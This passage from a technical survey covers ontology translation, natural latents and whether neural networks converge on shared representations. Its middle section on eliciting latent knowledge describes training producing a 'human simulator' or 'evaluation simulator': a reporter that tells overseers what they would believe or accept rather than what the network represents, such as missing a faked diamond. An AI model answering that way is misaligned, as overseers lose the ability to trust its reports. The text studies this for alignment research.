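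De Blanc suggests looking for a map between the two ontologies that preserves predictions, and using it to carry the goal across. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The map takes each new cell to an old one, or to several old ones with a probability for each, and a second map goes the other way. In a good pair of maps, either model can stand in for the other. Translating a new cell into the old model, taking a step there and translating back should give about the same prediction as taking the step in the new model. A computer started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the prediction error. The best of ten runs gave this map:

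| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The value of a new cell is the average value of the old cells it maps to, so the agent's goal is still to be at the right end and nowhere else. But the translation is not exact even here. In the new model, a step right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4. If we go through the old model and back, the step leads to cell 4 with a probability of only about 0.36, and to the right end with a probability of about 0.50.

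The map also doesn't determine what the programmers meant. Suppose they had told the agent to stand in the old cell 3, which was both the third cell from the left and the cell next to the right end. In the longer corridor, the third cell is in the middle and cell 4 is next to the right end. The same map gives the middle cell a value of about 0.5 and cell 4 a value of 1, so the agent would stand in cell 4, but nothing about the corridor's behaviour shows that the programmers intended this. The search also found several solutions that no small change could improve, so the translation may depend on where the search starts. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

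### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask a different question, which is when someone could be certain in advance that a translation exists, without knowing what the other model looks like. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob. Each has a model that assigns probabilities to observations and explains them with latent variables. Call Alice's latent variable *A* and Bob's *B*. Alice's variable translates into Bob's model if *A* is a function of *B*, so that the value of *B* always fixes the value of *A*. The two agents have to satisfy three assumptions:

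1. They assign the same probability to every combination of the observations in question.
2. They divide those observations into the same parts, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. These might be the states of two separate regions of a container of gas.
3. Each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the parts.

The third assumption is mediation. For Alice it means that *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | *A*) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | *A*) × *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | *A*), so once you know *A*, learning about one part gives you no more information about the other. If *A* is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, it comes close to mediating between two well-separated regions. You can estimate the temperature from one region's state and so predict what to expect in the other, but if you already know the temperature, the first region's state gives you almost no more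 information about the second.

A variable is redundant if either part alone determines it, so that it equals *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and also *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you could tell the colour from any one patch. A natural latent is a variable that both mediates and is redundant. Temperature is approximately a natural latent, since a thermometer in either region would give the same reading.

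The main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Let *M* be a mediator and *R* a redundant variable, and suppose that *M* did not determine *R*. Then for some value of *M*, *R* could still be, say, red or blue. Since *R* is redundant, *X*<sub>1</sub> alone would determine which, and so would *X*<sub>2</sub>. But *M* is a mediator, so the two parts vary independently once *M* is held fixed, and sometimes *X*<sub>1</sub> would indicate red while *X*<sub>2</sub> indicated blue. This contradicts the fact that both parts always give the same value of *R*, so *M* must determine *R*.

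So if Alice's latent is natural, it translates into Bob's model whatever Bob's latent is, because hers is redundant and his is a mediator, which means that his determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent is guaranteed to translate. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent. This is trivially a mediator, since *X*<sub>2</sub> can add nothing about *X*<sub>1</sub> once *X*<sub>1</sub> is known. To guarantee a translation, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Bob could also have chosen *X*<sub>2</sub>, so hers must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> as well. That makes it redundant, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural.

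The guarantee is only that Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's, not the reverse. Bob's latent might record the position and speed of every molecule in one region of the gas. Bob could compute Alice's temperature from that record, but Alice could not recover the record from the temperature. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

### A coin and two villages

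The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures errors in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a result you already know has none. *H*(*R* | *M*) is the average uncertainty about *R* that remains once you know *M*. If mediation fails by at most ε<sub>med</sub> bits and redundancy by at most ε<sub>red</sub> bits for each of two parts, then *H*(*R* | *M*) is at most ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>.

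In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She initially treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because someone who knew it would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. The candidate redundant variable is the median of the first batch, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second batch almost always has the same median. The medians could easily differ only if the coin is nearly fair.

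A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03. The second batch therefore leaves much doubt about the first batch's majority only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which is about 6 per cent of the possible biases. In those cases there is up to a full bit of uncertainty, so the average should be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias then determines the majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, because the first batch determines its own majority, so the bound can be cut to 0.058 bits. A direct estimate of the remaining uncertainty gives about 0.04 bits, which is close to the bound.

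The majority is not a natural latent, though, because it does not mediate. Coins with a 60 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of heads will almost certainly both give a majority of heads, so even if you know the majority, the number of heads in one batch still helps you predict the number in the next. Someone whose model includes the bias can say what the majority will probably be, but someone who records only the majority cannot work out the bias.

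A smaller example shows what can happen without a natural latent. Two villages are each wet on half of all days, and they have the same weather on nine days in ten:

| | Village 2 wet | Village 2 dry |
|---|---|---|
| Village 1 wet | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Village 1 dry | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Alice thinks that the weather forms over village 1 and usually spreads to village 2, so her latent is the weather in village 1. Bob thinks it forms over village 2, so his latent is the weather there. Both models give exactly the probabilities in the table, and both latents mediate, since each is one of the two observations. But if Bob's latent is "wet", Alice's is "wet" with probability 0.9 and "dry" with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty about Alice's latent is 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Her latent contains only one bit, so nearly half of its information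 can't be recovered from Bob's.

Alice could not have avoided this by choosing a different variable. For a variable to be redundant, each village's weather would have to give the same value for it in every combination that can occur. All four combinations in the table can occur, so only a constant meets this condition, and a constant cannot explain why the villages usually agree. A third forecaster might propose a regional front that each village independently follows about 95 per cent of the time. Her model would also fit the table, but knowing her front would still leave about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable.

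### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. They can disagree about other things, but they must assign identical probabilities to *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. The error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and imperfect redundancy, but there is no general guarantee that a small disagreement in predictions causes only a small error in the translation. The assumption is most doubtful in the cases where a network would be most interesting. For example, a network that predicts protein shapes much better than any biologist does not agree with biologists about them. The theorem may apply to how much household objects weigh, which people and networks could both predict well.

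The agents also have to divide up the observations in the same way. Suppose someone records whether village 1 is wet and whether the two villages match, instead of recording each village's weather. These two facts are independent, because village 1 is wet on half of all days, the villages match on 90 per cent of days, and both things happen on 45 per cent of days, which is half of 90 per cent. The new description contains the same information as the old one, but it leaves no connection for a latent variable to explain. As with Goodman's grue, the result depends on the choice of vocabulary, which the data do not determine.

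The bound also depends on how finely the agents divide things. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a loaded die. If each roll is a separate part, the errors add up over 1,000 parts and the bound becomes very weak. With two batches of 500 rolls instead, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias and the bound is much stronger.

The biggest open question is how often natural latents exist. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth conjectures that learners converge, and he ties this to the idea that most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. The theorem does not prove the conjecture, but Wentworth and Lorell offer some reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with little room to store information would benefit from using it. It is also the largest redundant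 variable, so a system that has to cope when any one of its inputs fails would benefit from tracking it. They add that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies have picked out most of the likely meanings before they hear the word, and they cite work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as evidence that networks converge. These are good reasons to look for natural latents in ordinary objects and physical quantities. However, any patch of a bicycle in a photograph can show its colour but not who owns it, so the reasons are less persuasive for concepts such as ownership.

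Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. It is about information and doesn't limit how much computation the translation takes. Suppose Bob's model stores the temperature in a cipher that nobody can break. The temperature is still a function of Bob's latent, so the theorem still holds, but Alice can't read it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents trying to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

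The theorem doesn't rule out alien concepts either. If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, it implies that her natural latents are functions of the network's latents. Translating in the other direction would require the network's concept to be natural and people to have a latent variable of their own that mediates between the same observations. They may not have one in a subject they understand poorly. Even if they do, the function that expresses the network's concept in their terms could be too complicated for anyone to understand.

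### Later work on the mathematics

Strict redundancy is hard to satisfy. A coin's bias, taken to every decimal place, does not satisfy it because no finite batch of flips fixes the bias that precisely. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a weaker condition, which requires only that someone who knows one part learns nothing further about the latent from the other part. They call a mediating latent "stochastic" if it meets this weaker condition and "deterministic" if it meets the strict one. Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, according to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, because a researcher can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

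Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. They published a proof in 2025, but one step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes counterexamples to one step in an attempted proof, although numerical evidence still suggested that the conjecture was true. They posted a new proof, *Redux*, in August 2026. If it is correct, researchers could look for a stochastic latent and still get the stronger guarantee of a deterministic one. One reader has pointed out that the claim fails if the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. A stochastic latent can use an extra coin toss to switch between two summaries of the data, which allows compromises that no single summary can achieve.

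Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is about models with many latent variables. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates it with 36 points on a plane that form four clusters in two groups. One model predicts each point from all the previous ones. Another has a variable for the centre of each group, one for the centre of each cluster and one for the clusters' common shape. A model's score on any selection of observations comes from adding up the entropy of every variable that contributes to them. The total is never lower than the entropy of those observations, and the closer it comes, the better the score. The point-by-point model scores perfectly on all 36 points together but badly on most smaller selections, because a late point depends on everything before it. The cluster model does well on most selections.

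If two models score perfectly on every selection, their concepts correspond, as long as a concept is taken to include both a latent variable and the more general ones above it. For example, the concept of a cluster includes both the cluster's centre and the centre of its group. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is the special case where one variable lies behind all the observations. Condensation therefore covers more of what people would ordinarily call an ontology, but the earlier difficulties remain. A perfect score is possible only if each observation on its own determines every latent variable above it. *Condensation and Relevance* explains that the theory also still assumes agents who agree about certain given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

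Another guarantee relies on variety in the data. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that if classes of observations differ enough from one another, they determine the hidden concepts behind them, without any assumption about the form of the concepts or how they generate the data. When the classes as a whole are not varied enough, comparing some of them can still identify some of the concepts.

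### The direct translator and the human simulator

If a translation exists, the obvious way to get it is to train the network to answer questions in ordinary language. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this might not work. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor predicts what a camera will show next from earlier footage and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery. A search procedure then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage would also look good if someone took the diamond and left a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has presumably represented the trick, since it correctly predicts what the camera will show. Engineers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions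 such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's latent variables into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator checks for a diamond at the points inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

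| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes, it is in the room" | "Yes, it is in the room" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake image | "No" | "Yes, it is in the room" |

People can supply reliable answers for the first two rows but not the third. Both reporters are always right on the cases people can check, so training error does not favor either one. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

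Christiano and colleagues consider possible remedies and look for a case that would defeat each one. The person who plans a trick could label the footage, since she knows things an observer would miss. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, and it would still miss one that relied on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people the physics, but training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process people can follow. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why. People could instead adopt the network's model of the world as their own. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they would not know how to use it to answer the question. This is de Blanc's problem again,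 except that now people have to change ontologies.

The report also considers penalising complicated reporters. This might favour a direct translator, which needs only something like a dictionary, over a human simulator, which needs a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a big enough predictor the penalty would favour the human simulator. The report does not conclude that the problem is insoluble, and leaves some ideas open, such as choosing training questions that a direct translator could answer much faster than a human simulator.

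Natural latents give only limited help here. If the vault has several working sensors and each reveals where the diamond is, the diamond's location is a good candidate for a natural latent. But in the cases that worry the engineers, a thief has tampered with every sensor, so no reading reveals the location and the variable is no longer redundant.

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that training on human text or judgements favours the human simulator. To predict what people will say about trees, a network has to learn how people decide whether something is a tree. Whether it really is one matters less, because a good enough fake would fool them. One commenter replied that a network would have to learn what the word actually refers to if it acted in the real world and people rewarded it for cutting down trees. The author answered that the same people would also reward it for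 replacing a tree with one made of papier-mâché. This seems right if the fake passes every check that people make. The commenter has a point about ordinary fakes, since people can walk up to the tree and scratch the bark.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the worry into a theorem. The paper counts an answer as honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. The theorem covers training methods that depend only on how a system behaves and don't distinguish between systems that perform optimally on the training cases. If whoever checks the answers makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, such a method may produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers that the checker would accept. In the paper's example, engineers train a network to say whether programs contain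 bugs, and give it only correct labels. The network might learn to detect bugs, or it might learn to predict what an engineer would conclude, and the difference would show up only with a bug too subtle for engineers to find. If the checker makes mistakes in training and their pattern is learnable, every system that performs optimally in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator.

The first result shows only that dishonesty may occur. It does not apply to methods that examine a network's internal activity, or that favour honest systems for some other reason. It also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the problem of translation. A network could therefore share our ontology completely and still learn to give the answers we expect instead of the ones it represents as true. False answers are not in themselves evidence that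 a network's concepts are foreign. Friedl and colleagues add that if the ontologies differ, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something the system's model does not include.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the distinction between the two reporters. During training, the network is told how good the oversight is for each example, from poor to good. When people later use the network, they ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The training is meant to teach the network how answers should change as oversight improves, so that it continues the pattern beyond the best oversight people can provide. But two networks could give the same answers at every level of oversight used in training and different answers at the ideal level, so the method's success depends on which pattern a network tends to continue.

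## Comparisons of networks with one another

The theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which two models must share a latent variable, but it doesn't establish how often trained networks meet those conditions. Researchers can look for shared structure more directly by comparing separately trained networks. Suppose a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text arrange the same things in the same way. Neither can have copied the arrangement from the other, so both may have learned it from the world that the photographs and text describe.

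Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, gave this argument its best-known form. Earlier work on the similarity of representations had mostly concerned computer vision. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the arrival of powerful language models gave Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers, a chance to see how far the similarity went. Huh and colleagues picture the world as a hidden variable *Z*, with an image *X* and a text *Y* as two views of it. Their hypothesis is that networks trained on either kind of data are converging on one statistical model of *Z*, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. The argument is roughly this:

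1. Networks with different designs, data and training goals come to represent the same items in similar ways.
2. The similarity grows as the networks get better at their tasks.
3. What the networks have in common is the world that produced their data.
4. So the best explanation is that better networks capture more of the world's structure.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that Huh and colleagues connect this with convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal how the world is. Similarly, a detective might believe two witnesses because their stories match. Her reasoning fails if both read the story in the same newspaper, and a similar worry applies to the third premise. But most of the dispute in 2026 was about the first two premises, and it depended on how to measure similarity.

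### Two measures of agreement

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A language network does the same with each caption. The coordinates of the two spaces don't correspond, so researchers compare which items lie close together in each space.

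Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap does this by counting. Pick a number *k*, and let *N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) be the *k* items closest to item *i* in network A, and *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) the *k* closest in network B. With *n* items, the score is

overlap = (1/*n*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*N*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>B</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both networks. Here is an invented example with five animals and *k* = 2, with the closer neighbour first:

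| Item | Vision network | Language network | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | tiger, dog | dog, goldfish | 1 of 2 |
| Tiger | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, tiger | tiger, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Goldfish | tiger, cat | cat, dog | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.8, whereas two unrelated networks would score *k*/(*n* − 1) = 0.5 on average. With *k* = 1, only the first name in each cell counts, and none of those match, so the overlap is 0. For example, the vision network puts the cat closest to the tiger, which looks like it, while the language network puts it closest to the dog, which is also a pet. The choice of *k* can therefore make the same two networks seem very similar or completely different.

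Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *Back into Plato's Cave* with one vision network and one language network, and found an overlap of 0.135. On average, about 1.35 of an image's ten neighbours were also among its caption's ten. That is about fourteen times the chance level of 0.01, but far below the maximum of 1. The hypothesis therefore rests less on the size of the overlap than on the finding that language networks that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision networks.

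The other common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, researchers make a table of how similar each item is to every other. They subtract the averages, so that uniformly high values do not count as a pattern, then measure how well the two tables match. The score is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other, and rotating or enlarging either space does not change it. CKA is a global measure because it counts every pair, including distant ones such as the wolf and the goldfish. Two networks could give every item the same nearest neighbours and still have a low CKA if one packed the mammals tightly together and the other spread them out. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA.

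### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is width, the number of values in each list. When the lists are long compared with the number of items, even two tables of random numbers match to some extent, and the chance level of CKA rises roughly in proportion to the width. Neighbour overlap mostly avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

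The other reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and networks with 24 and 48 layers give 1,152. The best of 1,152 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 288.

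Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a procedure called null calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each image gets a random one, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only about 5 per cent of the results exceed. A raw score *s* then becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. Suppose a small network scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the larger network goes from having the higher similarity to having the lower.

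Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It lowered the correlation between a language network's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only nearby items showed no agreement after calibration, which suggests that the networks place the same items close together but at different distances. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that shared a whole geometry would also share neighbours, but they leave open why only the neighbourhoods should converge.

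One possible answer, from Bangachev and colleagues, is that each object has a small number of attributes, and a network represents the object roughly as a sum of one direction for each attribute. A dog and a wolf are close because they share many attributes. If two networks represent the same attributes of a dog but give them different weights, the dog will have mostly the same neighbours in both networks, but at different distances. To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features. The features of vision and language networks often matched better than the original representations did. If this proposal is right, measures of whole representations may understate how many concepts two networks share.

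### Fifteen million pairs

A set of 1,024 images contains few close alternatives, so if only two show cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in any competent network. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the 1,024 original items but looked for their neighbours in larger collections, first a million pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web. The overlap between a vision and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with *k* = 1. With thousands of cars to choose from, the vision network's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language network's is a caption about the same model of car.

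When they enlarged the collection for two vision networks or two language networks, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language also held steady when *k* was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. With 15 million items, however, that is 150,000 neighbours, so the result shows agreement only on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, and conclude that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is coarse too.

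The trend with capability also weakened. With a million pairs and *k* = 10, better language networks no longer shared more neighbours with the vision network. Koepke and colleagues then tested 55 language networks, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 pairs. When capability was measured by each of four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from the older networks predicted the newer networks' overlap less accurately than the newer networks' average did. When it was measured by two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

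A short caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, which may have put the language networks at a disadvantage, so Koepke and colleagues also tested descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions helped, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They also compared the full ordering of distances between images, and on that measure vision and language networks agreed only 51 to 58 per cent as well as vision networks agreed with one another. Language networks agreed almost perfectly with one another about the fine ordering within a category, so that ordering is not just noise. Koepke and colleagues liken the two kinds of network to animals with overlapping *Umwelten*, or perceptual worlds.

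The details may still be real. A car's pose is as much a part of the world as its make, so two networks could both capture real structure and still differ in which things they represent as most similar.

### Shared links without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues compared measures that differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why their results differ. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. This is the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length, like the shortest set of roads that connects every town. With *n* items the tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of links that appear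 in both networks' trees.

After calibration, this score generally rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did, and all 204 pairs of networks scored above chance. You and colleagues then tested whether the networks also agree on the lengths of the links they share. They put both networks on a common scale and gave each shared link a weight of exp(−*d*/τ), where *d* is the difference between the logarithms of its two lengths. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is 10 per cent longer in one network, its weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

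| Strictness | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test can only lower the scores, and at τ = 0.01 even a mismatch of a few per cent removes most of a link's weight. The trend with capability also flattened as the test got stricter, which is more informative than the drop in scores. You and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

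### Tests of different strength

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October that the earlier studies reach conflicting conclusions because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if any two networks that pass the first must also pass the second. In the table, each test is stronger than those below it.

| What the networks must share | Example |
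|---|---|
| All distances, up to a common scale | The cat is twice as far from the wolf as from the dog in both |
| The order of all distances | The cat and dog are closer together than the wolf and goldfish in both |
| Each item's ranking of the others | Counting outwards from the cat, the animals come in the same order in both |
| Each item's *k* nearest neighbours | The cat has the same two nearest neighbours in both |

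The order of all distances determines both the neighbour sets and the spanning tree, but neither of these determines the other. The tests therefore form a lattice, in which some tests are stricter than others but not every pair can be ranked. Taken literally, the Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement at the top of the lattice, where the tests are strictest, but its main evidence is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

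Shi and colleagues reply to each of the later studies. They argue against Koepke and colleagues that if *k* stays fixed at ten while the collection grows, the nearest neighbours are closer to the item, so the test depends on finer distinctions. In their experiments with up to 16,384 images, the overlap fell by about a third each time the collection doubled, and they conclude that the collapse comes at least partly from this change of scale. This is correct, but Koepke and colleagues understood the change of scale the same way. Two identical representations would share all their neighbours at every scale, so the fall is still evidence that vision and language networks differ in the details.

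Shi and colleagues' reply to You and colleagues is more damaging. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. They found that such links make up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language networks share, so the score, which was meant to be global, mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The networks also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but this did not clearly increase with network size.

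They argue, against Gröger and colleagues, that calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold for a best match depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. If that chance level rises faster than the raw score, calibration reverses the order of two networks, as in the example with scores of 0.50 and 0.60. Shi and colleagues measured how consistently CKA rises with the size of the language network in four families, on a scale from −1 (always falls) to 1 (always rises).

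| Family | Raw CKA trend | Calibrated CKA trend |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared networks at a fixed layer, the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept the same sign as the raw one in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is an open question. That seems fair, but it hardly vindicates the Platonic hypothesis. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Shi and colleagues had also recorded a prediction beforehand that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before picking the best, but it reversed then too.

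The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues cap extreme values before scaling each representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the capping, the trend at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ networks went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. We would not expect skipping this step to reverse the trend if networks were steadily approaching a shared model of reality.

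Shi and colleagues also tested whether vision and language networks order all distances the same way but stretch them differently. If so, a single rising curve would convert one network's distances into the other's. In each of the 136 pairs they tested, such a curve fit almost no better than a straight line and left a good deal of mismatch, so the networks order the distances differently.

But networks with different distances may still have the same concepts. A network can stretch its representation in one direction and undo the stretch in the next layer, with no effect on its output. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress and reconstruct data, starting from different random weights. They compared 48 pairs at each amount of data. With plain training, no pair's distances matched closely, however much data was used. When they added a small penalty for large weights,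 the distances matched reliably once there was enough data. In these simple networks, the mismatch came from the random starting weights, even though both networks had learned the same task equally well.

### Untrained networks

High similarity scores can also mislead. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language networks and to untrained copies with random weights. The untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained networks. Neighbour overlap was also higher among the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

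An untrained network has learned nothing about science or popular misconceptions, so Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to architecture, since all these networks are transformers and process text in much the same way. Two questions that share most of their words will probably have similar representations even if the weights are random. Null calibration would not remove this kind of similarity, because shuffling the questions only estimates the score to expect if the networks' representations were unrelated. To show that learning about the world has made networks' representations more alike, researchers also need to show that they are more alike than those of untrained networks.

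In other comparisons in the same paper, trained networks have an average CKA of between 0.83 and 0.90, so the gap depends on which layers and problems go into the average. The result therefore doesn't show that training generally makes networks less similar. It also has less bearing on comparisons between images and captions. An untrained vision network receives only pixels, and photographs of a wolf and a dog may have very little in common at that level, so any match with the captions is more likely to have come from learning.

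Usama and Chang also found that the trained networks were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. If the networks were alike because they represented the world correctly, we would expect them to be most alike on the problems they get right.

### Agreement from a shared cause

Even if later work settles the measurement problems and shows that good networks converge, the third premise would still need a defence, because the networks share more than the world they represent. Many are transformers, and engineers train them for similar goals on overlapping internet data. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that overlap in data and tasks makes networks more similar. Koepke and colleagues likewise say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect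 the broad agreement they found.

Networks can also resemble one another because people shaped the data they learned from. The comparison by Gröger and colleagues included five families of vision network. Two were versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and another learned from images that people had sorted into categories. It is not surprising if these three families resemble networks that learned from human writing. The other two did not need captions or labels, so their agreement with language networks is better evidence of a resemblance that does not come from people. But people took most of the photographs, and they tend to photograph things they have words for.

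Landau and Keren raise a further difficulty, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that a pattern in a network becomes active at dogs, and also at horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. If a second network has a pattern that responds in exactly the same way, the two networks agree perfectly, but this doesn't show what either pattern represents. Landau and Keren think researchers would have to find out how the rest of the network uses the pattern. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data but rejects the Platonic explanation as unmotivated.

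The Platonic explanation could still be true, since the world could be one of several causes that the networks share. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, for instance by comparing networks with very different designs, or networks trained on data that no person had selected or described. If the networks still agreed, the case that their agreement comes from real structure in the world would be much stronger.

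Agreement among networks would still leave open whether they agree with people. If every vision network relied on the texture of sweaters, as in Freiesleben's example, the networks would agree with one another about something real but not with people. Language networks could also all have learned from human writing that the colour red enrages bulls. They would then agree with one another and with many people, but they would be wrong, because bulls cannot see red.

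## Comparisons of network categories with human judgements

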